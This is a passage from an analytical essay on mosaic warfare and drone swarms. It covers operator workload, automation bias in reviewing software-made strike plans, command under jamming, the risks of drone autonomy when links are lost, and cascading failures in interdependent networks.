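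One commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software's choice of robots. The software was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tasks, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A swarm of a hundred was manageable because software chose the robots, and its size became a burden again when the commander had to choose them.

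Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, workload rose with the number of ground robots, and overall performance often fell. She noted that ground robots have to deal with kerbs and other barriers that drones often avoid. Better automation probably also explains some of the difference, since the OFFSET robots planned their own routes and usually tried to clear blockages themselves.

There are reasons for some caution about the 3% figure. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and each used it for three to eight hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model built for a different task. One commander thought visual demands contributed most to the workload. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the network. The exercise is good evidence that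 an expert with a support crew can direct a hundred robots, but low workload doesn't show that the commander would have noticed if the software had sent the wrong robot.

Designers are still trying to give operators a clearer view. *FleetScape* (2026) proposes a mixed-reality version of the model on a table, with virtual objects shown in the operator's real surroundings. Many existing interfaces spread information over camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, so operators have to piece the scene together and mentally rotate it to match a drone's direction. A clearer view should reduce the time that drones wait unnoticed, but it helps less with a plan that looks sensible on the map and assigns the strike to the wrong drone.

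### Interfering too much

An operator with time to spare can also do harm. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the people whose display gave scheduling advice became fixated on it. The software suggested ways to relieve one busy period at a time, and its suggestions sometimes created another busy period. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing, and problems then accumulated late in the session.

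In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often software prompted operators to consider a new plan for a network of different vehicles. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and frequently imposed new plans of their own did particularly badly. However, going along with the software is wise only when its plans are good.

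Another reason to delay new orders is neglect benevolence, the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it settles. Suppose ten scattered drones need 60 seconds to gather within radio range of each other. If the operator sends the group to a new area after 20 seconds, the drones that haven't arrived yet may miss the order. Finding and redirecting them then takes longer than waiting would have.

Neglect time is the longest an operator can safely leave a unit alone, while neglect benevolence sets a minimum wait before stepping in. If the drones in the example can work alone for 270 seconds after an order, the operator should step in between 60 and 270 seconds after giving it. A new order can restart the minimum wait, so an anxious operator who keeps giving orders may never let the swarm settle.

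Something similar happened in the OFFSET exercise on 16 November, when the team wanted to impress distinguished visitors. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but the commander on this shift began issuing orders early to get the swarm moving. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the workload estimates counted as overload, compared with under 5% in the rest of the shift. Stress and the large number of launches probably also contributed.

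People can learn to time their interventions better. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to redirect a simulated swarm while it was changing shape. With practice, they came close to the best moment to intervene, and a display showing how close the robots were to agreement helped them. The simulated robots faced no enemy, though, and an operator who sees a bus approaching the target can't wait for the swarm to settle before intervening.

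### The mosaic wargames

If software proposes complete plans, a commander has to judge those plans instead of directing each drone. Clark and colleagues ran three wargames, set in about 2035, partly to find out whether commanders would trust such proposals. In one game, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In another, they faced a regional power that was attacking US allies. In the last and hardest game, they attacked a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

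Two US teams played each scenario, with forces of roughly equal total strength. The traditional team used the force that current Pentagon plans would produce, and planned its operations by hand. The mosaic team had a command group that set the strategy and three planning groups that each controlled a third of the mosaic units. In each turn, which represented two to six hours of fighting, the stand-in software auctioned the tasks among the units and offered a planning group three plans. The enemy followed a script that the referees could change in response to the US teams' moves.

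The mosaic groups planned faster than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Participants regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them rather than planning from scratch. The mosaic team also carried out more actions at once. In the last game, it reached its objectives after two of the three phases, while the traditional team never reached them. The mosaic team lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

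Clark and colleagues measured complexity by counting the combinations of sensor, command post and weapon that each group of units could form. In the last game, at least three-quarters of the mosaic groupings scored higher than at least three-quarters of the traditional ones. This follows largely from how a mosaic force is built. Three destroyers that can each sense, command and fire offer 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, while ten sensors, three command posts and ten launchers offer 300. The score doesn't show that an enemy would be confused, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't test without a live opponent.

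Clark and colleagues also acknowledge other weaknesses. The mosaic team had more people in total, which may have let it plan more tasks. The games assumed that engineers had solved problems with supply, communications, control software and autonomous vehicles. They included enemy jamming, but units in contact could always exchange data. Clark and colleagues also suggest that the traditional team might have planned faster with better software of its own.

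In the last game, returning players on the traditional team sped up another way, by letting the crews under their command make more of the decisions, and the gap in the number of actions narrowed. As losses mounted, the team went back to detailed planning, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth. Armed forces could therefore gain some of the benefit by delegating more to people, though perhaps not when the fighting is heaviest.

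The games are reasonable evidence that commanders can plan quickly with such software if everything else works. They can't show that a real mosaic force would win, because their assumptions rule out many of the ways it could fail.

### Acceptance and trust

Participants quickly accepted the software and most of its proposals, including some with unusual tactics. Clark and colleagues present this under the hypothesis that commanders can come to trust such a system. They also write that participants tended to accept the proposals "without significant question or analysis", and they attribute this to the simplified software and units.

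Some participants asked which units would need to communicate, how the operation would unfold on a map and why a particular unit was necessary. The stand-in software couldn't give the detailed descriptions they wanted. They probably gained some understanding of the software by adjusting the settings and seeing how the proposals changed, but this would not have revealed a mistake in the data that all the proposals relied on.

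Accepting a plan in the game was also easier than rejecting all three, because rejection meant rerunning the software with new orders, which took time in a game that measured speed. Clark and colleagues concede that repeated runs could reduce a mosaic force's advantage in tempo. Participants also focused on a single merit score, which gave them less reason to examine the plans closely. In the launcher mission, such a score would favour a strike by B without showing that B carries the larger warhead.

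Trust in software is justified if people accept its good plans and reject its bad ones, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of justified trust. Suppose software proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are bad. One reviewer accepts everything. Another rejects eight of the bad plans and, by mistake, five good ones. The second reviewer's acceptance rate is lower, at 87%, but only two bad plans get through instead of ten.

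| | Accepts everything | Checks the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 100 | 87 |
| Bad plans caught | 0 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 93 |

A reviewer who accepts every plan appears to trust the software more but provides no protection. If one plan in 100 is bad, that reviewer is right 99% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches the bad plan but wrongly rejects five good ones is right only 95% of the time, but may still be the better choice if the bad plan would hit a bus.

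Clark and colleagues do not report a test of whether participants' trust was justified. To run one, researchers would have to mix bad plans in with the good ones and count how many the participants caught. Airports similarly test their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

### Automation bias and what reduces it

Experiments in other fields suggest that commanders would miss some bad plans because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Many of the students with the aid also followed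 its wrong advice, even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Analysts have also linked automation bias to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

Adding a second person may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid hadn't reported and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but they still missed problems the aid didn't report. A commander could likewise learn to question a strange plan and still overlook a bystander the software didn't report.

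Clark and colleagues hope that explanations will help commanders to trust unfamiliar plans, but explanations may make commanders too trusting. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested people on three sets of decisions with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and didn't improve the combined results of person and AI. An explanation is more useful for checking if it contains something the commander can compare with other information. For example, "B strikes with a 10-kilogram warhead, 40 metres from the flats" could prompt the commander to object that the strike is too close to people's homes, whereas "B strikes because it has the highest score" gives the commander little to check.

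*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they see or accept an AI system's answer. In the study, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the system's help. In some versions, they had to make their own choice first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. Together, these versions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective versions most, so an armed force that let its operators pick their favourite interface might end up with a less effective one.

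In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin found that people who saw a second opinion alongside an AI system's recommendation followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more correct ones. Participants who could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion sometimes avoided this side effect. The three plans in the mosaic wargames came from the same software, so they were not independent opinions. If the software had the wrong position for the flats, all three plans would contain the same error. A rival plan would be a better check if it came from a different program or a human planner with separate information.

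Most of these experiments involved ordinary decisions or simulated flights, not military strikes. Soldiers who know that a mistake could kill someone may check more carefully, but they also have less time and more stress. Still, the results are enough to show that armed forces shouldn't assume a person in the loop will catch the software's errors.

Better checking also reduces the number of drones one person can manage. If a forced delay adds 30 seconds to every interaction in the original example, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5, the same loss that waiting caused. A launcher driving at 40 km/h moves about 330 metres during the delay. Designers could limit the loss of fan-out by requiring the delay only for strikes and for role changes that bring in a different weapon. If these make up a tenth of all interactions, the average interaction takes 33 seconds instead of 30, and fan-out falls only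 to about 9.

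## What happens to command when communications fail

A pause for thought before a strike helps only if the operator's answer can still reach the drone. So far, the operator in the launcher mission has had a working link with a few seconds of lag. An enemy with jammers would try to break that link, and hills or tall buildings can also block it. Someone else may then have to take command of the drones, or the drones may have to act on the instructions they already have.

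### Commanders chosen by their radio links

Armed forces usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a radio network to match. Clark and colleagues instead propose a "context-centric" approach, in which commanders control whichever units they can currently reach. They argue that Pentagon networks have failed partly because planners started with a preferred chain of command, which may require a network that nobody can build or afford.

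The software works out which units are in contact, leaves out those that are too hard to reach or not needed for the task, and gives each commander few enough units to manage. If jamming breaks up a large force, the software divides it into cells, each with its own commander and working internal links. It therefore decides which person commands the drones as well as what roles the drones have.

A follow-up study by the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, proposes giving command to the qualified human operator whose point in the network has the most links. If a major at headquarters can reach two units and a lieutenant near the town can reach five, the lieutenant takes over. If the enemy then jams four of the lieutenant's links, command passes back to the major. An enemy who can choose which links to jam therefore has some influence over who is in charge.

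A lot depends on what "qualified" means. APAN's *Some Fundamental Concepts of C2 in Contested Environments* points out that a commander can normally delegate authority whatever equipment is in use, but can delegate control only to someone with the means to exercise it. The lieutenant has the means because he can communicate with the drones. Whether he may approve a strike beside a block of flats depends on whether his superiors delegated that authority before the jamming started. The major may have the authority but can't reach the drones. If nobody planned for this, neither officer can properly order the strike.

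Clark and colleagues expect "very junior leaders with minimal staff" to take command in this way, which is one of their main reasons for wanting planning software. They argue that without a staff, a junior officer may decide badly or fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. Their argument is reasonable, but an officer without a staff also has nobody to help check the software's plans.

They describe the benefits of the whole approach as "largely theoretical". Their wargames assumed that at least one unit in each mosaic force could hear from the commander periodically and that units could relay messages to one another. The games therefore provide little evidence about a force that loses all contact with its commander.

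### A force splits and rejoins

Suppose a captain commands A, B and C, and a lieutenant closer to the town commands D, the drone with the better camera. At 14:00 the captain approves the plan in which A searches, B relays and C strikes, but C must wait for final approval before attacking.

At 14:05 the enemy starts jamming. The captain can still reach A, but B and C can reach only the lieutenant, so the software moves them into his cell.

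Each cell now has to guess what the other is doing. Clark and colleagues propose that units use their own sensors and predictive models to do this between updates, and cite a patent on self-driving cars that predict how other vehicles will behave. But a self-driving car can usually detect the vehicles around it, whereas the captain's software can't detect C at all. If each drone has a 5% chance per minute of doing something the model didn't predict, a prediction about one drone has a 60% chance of still being right after ten minutes. The chance that all three predictions are still right is about 21%.

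The lieutenant has inherited two drones and a task order that gives the launcher's likely position, sets a high priority and bans large warheads near the flats. His software suggests that D search, B relay and C strike, which is a good plan. D finds the launcher, and at 14:13 the lieutenant approves C's attack.

A minute earlier, the captain learned that buses were on their way to evacuate the flats and cancelled the strike, but her message reached only A. When the jamming stops at 14:14, C is a minute from the target and the software has two contradictory orders.

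If C follows the newest order, it attacks, although the lieutenant didn't know about the buses. If it follows the senior officer's order, it turns away. Turning away is right here, but the same rule would let a captain's approval override a lieutenant who called off an attack because he saw a bus. A safer rule is that any cancellation stands until one person has seen both orders, though some launchers will escape in the meantime. An auction can't resolve this because it selects which drone should strike, and the officers disagree about whether any drone should.

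Clark and colleagues foresee this kind of conflict and say the software shouldn't split related tasks between commanders, who may set inconsistent priorities and be unable to talk to each other. But the software can only group drones that can communicate, and here the jamming separated drones working on the same task. The software could have kept the strike with one officer only by suspending it or by leaving out the drones that officer couldn't reach.

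### What a cut-off drone may do

Now suppose C loses contact with both officers. It has four basic choices, and each relies on a permission that somebody gave in advance.

| Choice | What somebody must already have authorised | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A flight home with a live warhead | The enemy can drive drones away by jamming them |
| Wait | Circling in a set area for a set time | The battery runs down and the target may leave |
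| Continue the approved task | The task, even if conditions have changed since | Nobody can correct an outdated order |
| Take a new role | A range of roles, including combinations nobody has reviewed | The drone may do something its commander would have refused |

Returning can be risky, even though it seems cautious, because the route may cross friendly troops or a town. Waiting only postpones the decision. If C has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 7 to get home, it can circle for at most 5 minutes and still return.

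The risk of letting a drone continue after it loses contact depends on its task. A drone approved to photograph a road can usually finish and bring back the pictures. Before approving an attack on a launcher, the commander must accept that nobody may be able to stop the attack if contact is lost. Taking on a new role needs the widest permission. Letting a cut-off relay drone start searching adds little danger, but letting a search drone start attacking allows the software to attack a target that no person has decided to attack.

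Clark and colleagues lean towards having units continue their task when communications fail. They expect units to operate autonomously once they have a task, and to report when they finish, when they can't finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force. A cut-off drone can't send these reports, so the task order would also have to specify what it should do in each case if nobody answers.

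### How an approval goes stale

A launcher driving at 40 km/h travels two kilometres in three minutes. If nobody saw which way it went, it could then be anywhere in an area of about 13 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is about 140 square kilometres. By then, an approval to attack "the launcher at the crossroads" may apply to an empty crossroads or to a different vehicle.

An approval can already be out of date when the commander gives it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that units could move out of position, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander is choosing between plans. They expect this delay to be much shorter than in traditional planning, which is probably true, but a launcher can move in a few minutes.

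Long flights make the problem worse. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes soldiers using a laptop to give each drone a target before they launch it at Russian-held territory dozens of kilometres away. Their commander lists bases, ammunition depots and air-defence systems as targets. At 120 km/h, a drone would take half an hour to fly 60 kilometres. Unlike a depot, an air-defence vehicle driving at 40 km/h could be 20 kilometres away by then.

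A drone that keeps its camera on a moving target solves part of this, because it can still locate a launcher that has moved since the approval. But an approval also depends on a judgement about who is nearby, and a bus can pull up next to a stationary launcher. The people near an ammunition depot can change too.

Commanders could put an expiry time on each approval. Suppose a captain approves a drone strike on a mobile launcher after checking the area within 500 metres of it. At 40 km/h the launcher can leave that area in 45 seconds, so the approval should lapse after 45 seconds without contact, or sooner if buses use the road. For an isolated depot, the limit might be hours. The right limit depends on which relevant fact is likely to change first, and someone has to work that out before the drone takes off.

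### The argument from jamming

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that jamming leaves armed forces little choice but to adopt them. If a drone needs a person to steer it all the way, an enemy who jams the link can defeat it without shooting it down. A drone that makes some of the decisions itself can finish its mission without the link.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* provides the best-known figures. Drones that can navigate on their own engage their targets successfully about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that need constant manual control. Autonomous navigation often reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two sets of figures are consistent, because if each manually controlled drone has a 15% chance and the attempts are independent, nine of them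 have about a 77% chance of at least one success, roughly the same as a single drone with autonomous navigation.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the study draws on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. According to the study, the drones are expected to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point. That may be accurate enough for attacking a column of trucks in a field, but not a launcher parked next to a block of flats.

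According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread to short-range attack drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, lists greater autonomy among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains, together with longer-range systems and success in the Black Sea, so it is hard to tell how much autonomy contributed by itself.

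In most of these systems, a person still picks the target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider interview with a former Ukrainian drone operator, describes a function called target lock. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps tracking it if the link fails. The link can fail even without jamming. One type of drone, the Hornet, sometimes loses its satellite link because a steep dive points the antenna the wrong way.

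Ukraine has also described drones that came closer to acting independently. In June 2025 it smuggled drones on trucks to positions near Russian air bases and said it had hit 41 aircraft. By its account, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. Military aircraft parked on an air base are much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than a launcher in a town is.

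None of this amounts to a force that reassigns its own roles under jamming. CSIS found that swarming was still at the stage of small experiments, and KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna*, an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes a new DARPA initiative that goes further, with drone teams that would make a new plan when they lose a member, without waiting for detailed orders. The site cites jamming, false signals and attacks on control stations as reasons for this. Ukraine's experience supports the claim that these threats are serious, but it doesn't yet show that reassigning roles on board is a good answer to them.

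### Ways to keep the link

Jamming makes autonomy necessary only if armed forces can't protect the link. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is strong evidence that a force under heavy jamming can keep a person in control to the end. But a cable can snag, and its length limits the drone's range, so these drones would suit only some parts of a widely scattered mosaic force.

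Radio links can also become harder to jam. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes equipment that lets operators switch between six frequency bands, and a reconnaissance drone that can navigate by recognising landmarks, so the two approaches are compatible. Russia uses another method, according to Moroziuk (2026) in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, by fitting long-range attack drones that carry cameras with mesh networks, in which each unit can pass on messages for the others. A mosaic force would need a network of this kind anyway. It gives messages another route if one link fails, but a route through several drones is lost if the enemy shoots down enough of them.

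### Should a lost link widen or narrow a drone's freedom?

Critics of more autonomy argue that a drone should be allowed to do less when jamming cuts its link, because it has lost the person who could notice a mistake or a change in the situation. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He suggests that an operator guide the drone to the target area and then let it search only there.

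One objection to making drones always give up when they lose contact is that an enemy could then disable them by jamming the link. This objection is serious for relay and search drones, which have little reason to stop working, and for an attack on a launcher that is about to fire. But if drones are instead allowed to do more when they lose contact, an enemy can use jamming to remove the human from the decision.

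How much control the operator loses depends on when the link fails. In the earlier example, B needed two minutes to reach the launcher, and the operator could not stop it in the last 20 seconds. If the link fails in those 20 seconds, letting B finish takes no control away from the operator. If it fails at the start, B flies for 100 seconds in which the operator could have stopped it and saved the bus.

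Target lock can cover both cases. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, drawing on the same Business Insider interview, says the function tracks the target during the last seconds of flight. CSIS reports locks at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions, distances that B would take one to two minutes to fly. The case for finishing the attack is therefore much stronger for a short lock than for a long one, although both are called target lock.

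Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly the drones manually until the final approach and that full autonomy, even if technically possible, is hardly desirable militarily. Armed forces have their own reasons to limit a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, since it can also hit their own troops.

### When an order no longer fits

Officers had to act without contact long before drones did. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) trace mission command to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who gave his commanders general directives instead of detailed orders. The German army later required junior leaders to act on their own initiative and judgement. This let it fight over large distances, where headquarters couldn't follow every move.

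Suppose the lieutenant's order is to destroy the launcher before it can fire at a nearby port. He loses contact, then sees that the launcher has fired all its missiles and the crew has left. He is still under orders to attack, but doing so would no longer protect the port, so he can decide that destroying an empty launcher doesn't justify an explosion next to people's homes. C would probably attack, because an empty launcher looks much like a loaded one. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's AI compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

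A programmer could add a rule about empty launchers. The next surprise might be a ceasefire or a crew trying to surrender, and each would need its own rule and a way for the drone to detect it. People also misjudge such situations, especially when tired or frightened, but a lieutenant can notice a problem that nobody listed in advance.

Context-centric command keeps this advantage as long as each cell has an officer who can reach its drones. But mission command also relies on preparation. Simonetti and Tripodi quote a description of it as a culture that armies must teach from the start of basic training, and in which people accepted into the profession form a "special bond" with their comrades. A captain who has trained with a lieutenant for a year has some idea what he will do if they lose radio contact. If software picks a lieutenant because he has the most links, the captain may never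 have met him, and he may know only what the task order says about her plans.

Simonetti and Tripodi worry that good communications will weaken mission command well before any jamming starts. Headquarters that can watch a unit are tempted to direct it. During the 2003 advance into Iraq, the entire chain of command above the 1st Marine Division could follow its movements from afar. In Afghanistan, the commander of the whole theatre often had to approve targets for squads and platoons. When jamming starts, a lieutenant who has spent years passing such requests upwards might have to decide on a strike alone for the first time.

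## How a failure spreads through dependent parts

Jamming can stop a strike without damaging any drones, because the striker depends on the radio link. Drones also depend on one another. If the enemy shoots down relay drone B, search drone A and strike drone C still work, but A's reports no longer reach C. Engineers call it a cascade when one part's failure causes the parts that depend on it to fail.

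A failed unit can stop providing a service that others need, pass on false data that they treat as true, or leave work that overloads the units that take it over. Several units can also fail at once because they share something faulty, such as a map or a program. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can happen without any unit bringing down another.

### What alternative paths protect against

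Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office behind mosaic warfare, described its aim as "not relying on monolithic single points of failure", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His reasoning holds as long as failures don't spread. Suppose a strike needs five parts, each of which works 95% of the time, and the parts fail independently. One chain of five parts succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. If the force has three separate chains and needs only one to work, the probability rises to 1 − (1 − 0.774)³, or about 0.988.

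The economist Schimmelpfennig (2021), in *F-35 O-Ring Production Functions versus Mosaic Warfare*, compares two F-35 fighters with eight small units. Each fighter has to observe, orient, decide and act, while each small unit does only one of these jobs, so the split force has two units for each. If every function works with probability $p$, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{fighters}} = 1-\left(1-p^4\right)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{split}} = \left(1-(1-p)^2\right)^4.$$

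A radar fault on one fighter and a weapon fault on the other are enough to defeat the pair. The split force fails only if it loses both units that do the same job. At $p = 0.9$, the fighters succeed 88% of the time and the split force 96%. At $p = 0.7$, the figures are 42% and 69%.

Schimmelpfennig's calculation leaves out the network that connects the small units. He acknowledges that the mission would fail if an enemy compromised the network, whereas an isolated F-35 could still try to carry on. This omission can reverse the result. If the small units share one network, their chance of success must be multiplied by the chance that the network works. At $p = 0.9$, the split force is better only if the network works at least 92% of the time. At $p = 0.7$, 62% is enough. Splitting up therefore helps most when individual units are likely to fail but the network is not.

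DARPA also paid RAND, a US research organisation, to study mosaic forces. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) models two sides dividing their forces among several battlefields. The mosaic side could exploit an opponent that had to allocate its force in larger units, but this advantage shrank as the forces grew. The advantage lasted at any force size if the sides had several capabilities whose effects differed between battlefields.

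When platforms failed at random, the main effect was a smaller force, though a small mosaic force could tolerate higher failure rates. A simple case shows why. If each unit independently has a 20% chance of failing, a side with one large unit and a side with four small units both lose 20% of their force on average, but the first loses everything 20% of the time and the second only 0.16% of the time.

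RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) used agent-based models, which simulate many units that each follow their own rules. It found that splitting capabilities between units could speed up operations against simple targets, which require few capabilities. Splitting them also helped against more complex targets when the units were well coordinated, and the study calls this coordination a critical need for future investment. The finding supports the mosaic idea, but relying on this coordination makes nearly every unit depend on the coordinating software.

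A third RAND study, *Distributed Kill Chains* by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, compares a mosaic force with the human immune system. Many kinds of cell work together to find and destroy an infection, and the body can lose individual cells and still defend itself. A mosaic force could likewise survive the loss of individual platforms, though it might be inefficient and would need robust communications. O'Donoughue and colleagues acknowledge that the immune system fights on its own ground and with superior numbers, advantages an attacking force may lack. They also note that a broken link affects the whole kill chain.

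Another case is NIFC-CA, a US Navy project that lets one platform detect a cruise missile and another shoot it down. Its original design included a radar aircraft and a system called JLENS as long-range sensors. The Pentagon cancelled JLENS, but NIFC-CA survived. This is only a modest example of the value of an alternative path, because nobody had to find the replacement during a battle. NIFC-CA's engineers also defined and tested its kill chains in advance, so the project doesn't show how well a force can form new ones after losses.

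### Losing a service that others need

A second relay gives a drone another way to send its messages, but relying on a vehicle for recharging means the drone can fail if the vehicle is lost. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) distinguishes connecting links, such as the relay, from dependence, such as the need for recharging. Real systems often contain both. In the mathematical model in *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013), extra connecting links between two networks made the system more robust, however strongly the networks depended on each other. Dependence makes a system less robust, especially when it runs both ways.

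The usual example is a power grid, where power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes how one failed station can shut down computers, which shuts down other stations, until more than half of the system has shut down.

A modular force could have similar loops. Suppose five ground vehicles recharge five relay drones. Drone 1 gets its power from vehicle 1, which gets its orders through drone 1, and the other pairs work the same way. The drones communicate in a line, in the order 1–2–3–4–5. The vehicles pass supplies along a different line, 3–1–4–2–5. A unit works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. One loss then destroys the whole system:

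1. The enemy shoots down drone 2. Drone 1 is now cut off, but drones 3, 4 and 5 keep working as a group.
2. Vehicles 1 and 2 stop because their drones have stopped.
3. Vehicles 3, 4 and 5 can no longer reach each other, because vehicles 1 and 2 connected them. They stop too, and the last three drones lose their power.

If the drones hadn't needed the vehicles, three of the five would have survived.

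*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyzes very large systems of this kind. It models two networks in which links connect the nodes (here, the drones or vehicles) at random. Each node in one network depends on exactly one node in the other, and vice versa. An attack removes some nodes, and failures spread until no more nodes fail.

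If both networks have an average of $k$ links per node and a share $p$ of the nodes survives the attack itself, the share $P$ still working at the end satisfies

$$P = p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right)^2.$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the large working group in its own network. The equation squares it because the node's partner must also belong to the working group in the other network. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

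The table shows the results for an average of four links per node.

| Nodes left after the attack | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily as the attack removes more nodes. The dependent pair does only slightly worse at first, but then drops from 37% to nothing when the attack removes another 1% of the nodes. If each node has k links on average, the share of nodes that must survive the attack is about 2.455/k for the pair and 1/k for a single network. With four links per node, these limits are 61% and 25%.

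In the model, having a few hubs with many links makes two dependent networks more vulnerable to random losses, although it makes a single network more resilient. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For example, a relay drone that serves half the force could stop working if the vehicle that recharges it is lost.

The model counts a small group cut off from the rest as lost, but in a real force that group may still be able to fight. A real drone with a charged battery also keeps flying for a while after its vehicle stops, and a commander may find it another vehicle. The limit is sharp only in very large networks. Random variation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of nodes, or about 10% for a force of 100 units, so some forces of that size would collapse earlier than others. The model therefore supports the claim that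 mutual dependence can make a collapse sudden better than it predicts the exact point at which a force would collapse.

Reducing the dependence softens the collapse. In Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, only some nodes in each network depend on the other network. When this share was small enough, the networks still failed in a cascade, but the working group shrank gradually as the initial damage increased. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give the critical share for two similar random networks as

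$$q_c = 1-\frac{\sqrt{2k+1}-1}{k}.$$

With four links per node, this is exactly one half. An armed force could therefore try to give more than half of its drones their own power supply or a way to work without orders.

This reassuring result depends on links that can connect any two nodes, however far apart. Bashan and colleagues also modelled grids in which each node links only to its neighbours, as drones with short-range radios might. In these grids, any dependence between the networks made the collapse abrupt. A single grid breaks up gradually and loses its large working group after losing about 41% of its nodes. Two fully dependent grids collapse when each has lost about 17%, possibly with no warning.

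The nodes in these grids depend on partners chosen at random, at any distance, whereas a drone would probably depend on a nearby vehicle. Drones can also move to close a gap. These differences could make a real force more or less vulnerable than the grid, so designers shouldn't assume that a little dependence is harmless.

### False data that others act on

If a drone stops transmitting, the software can treat that as a failure and replace it, but it may assign more important work to a drone that reports false data.

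Suppose a fault makes A report a strike score of 10 instead of its true score of 2. The plan in which A strikes, B relays and C searches appears to be worth 10 + 8 + 9 = 27, so the software chooses it over the original plan, worth 24. The new plan is really worth only 19. A gets the strike role because it is faulty, and the change looks like an improvement to the commander.

Agreement between drones can make such errors harder to spot. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a missile launcher or a lorry, and each camera identifies it correctly 90% of the time. If three cameras make independent mistakes and all report a launcher, the chance that they are right is about 99.9%. If only A saw the vehicle and the other two drones repeated its report, the chance is still 90%. An operator who sees three matching reports can't tell which case applies without knowing where the reports came from.

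The number of reports can grow without any new observation. Suppose unit A reports seeing a launcher to unit B, which passes the report to unit C. C's message then reaches A and looks like confirmation. If A's software raises its confidence in the sighting and sends the report out again, the team becomes more certain about an observation that nobody has checked.

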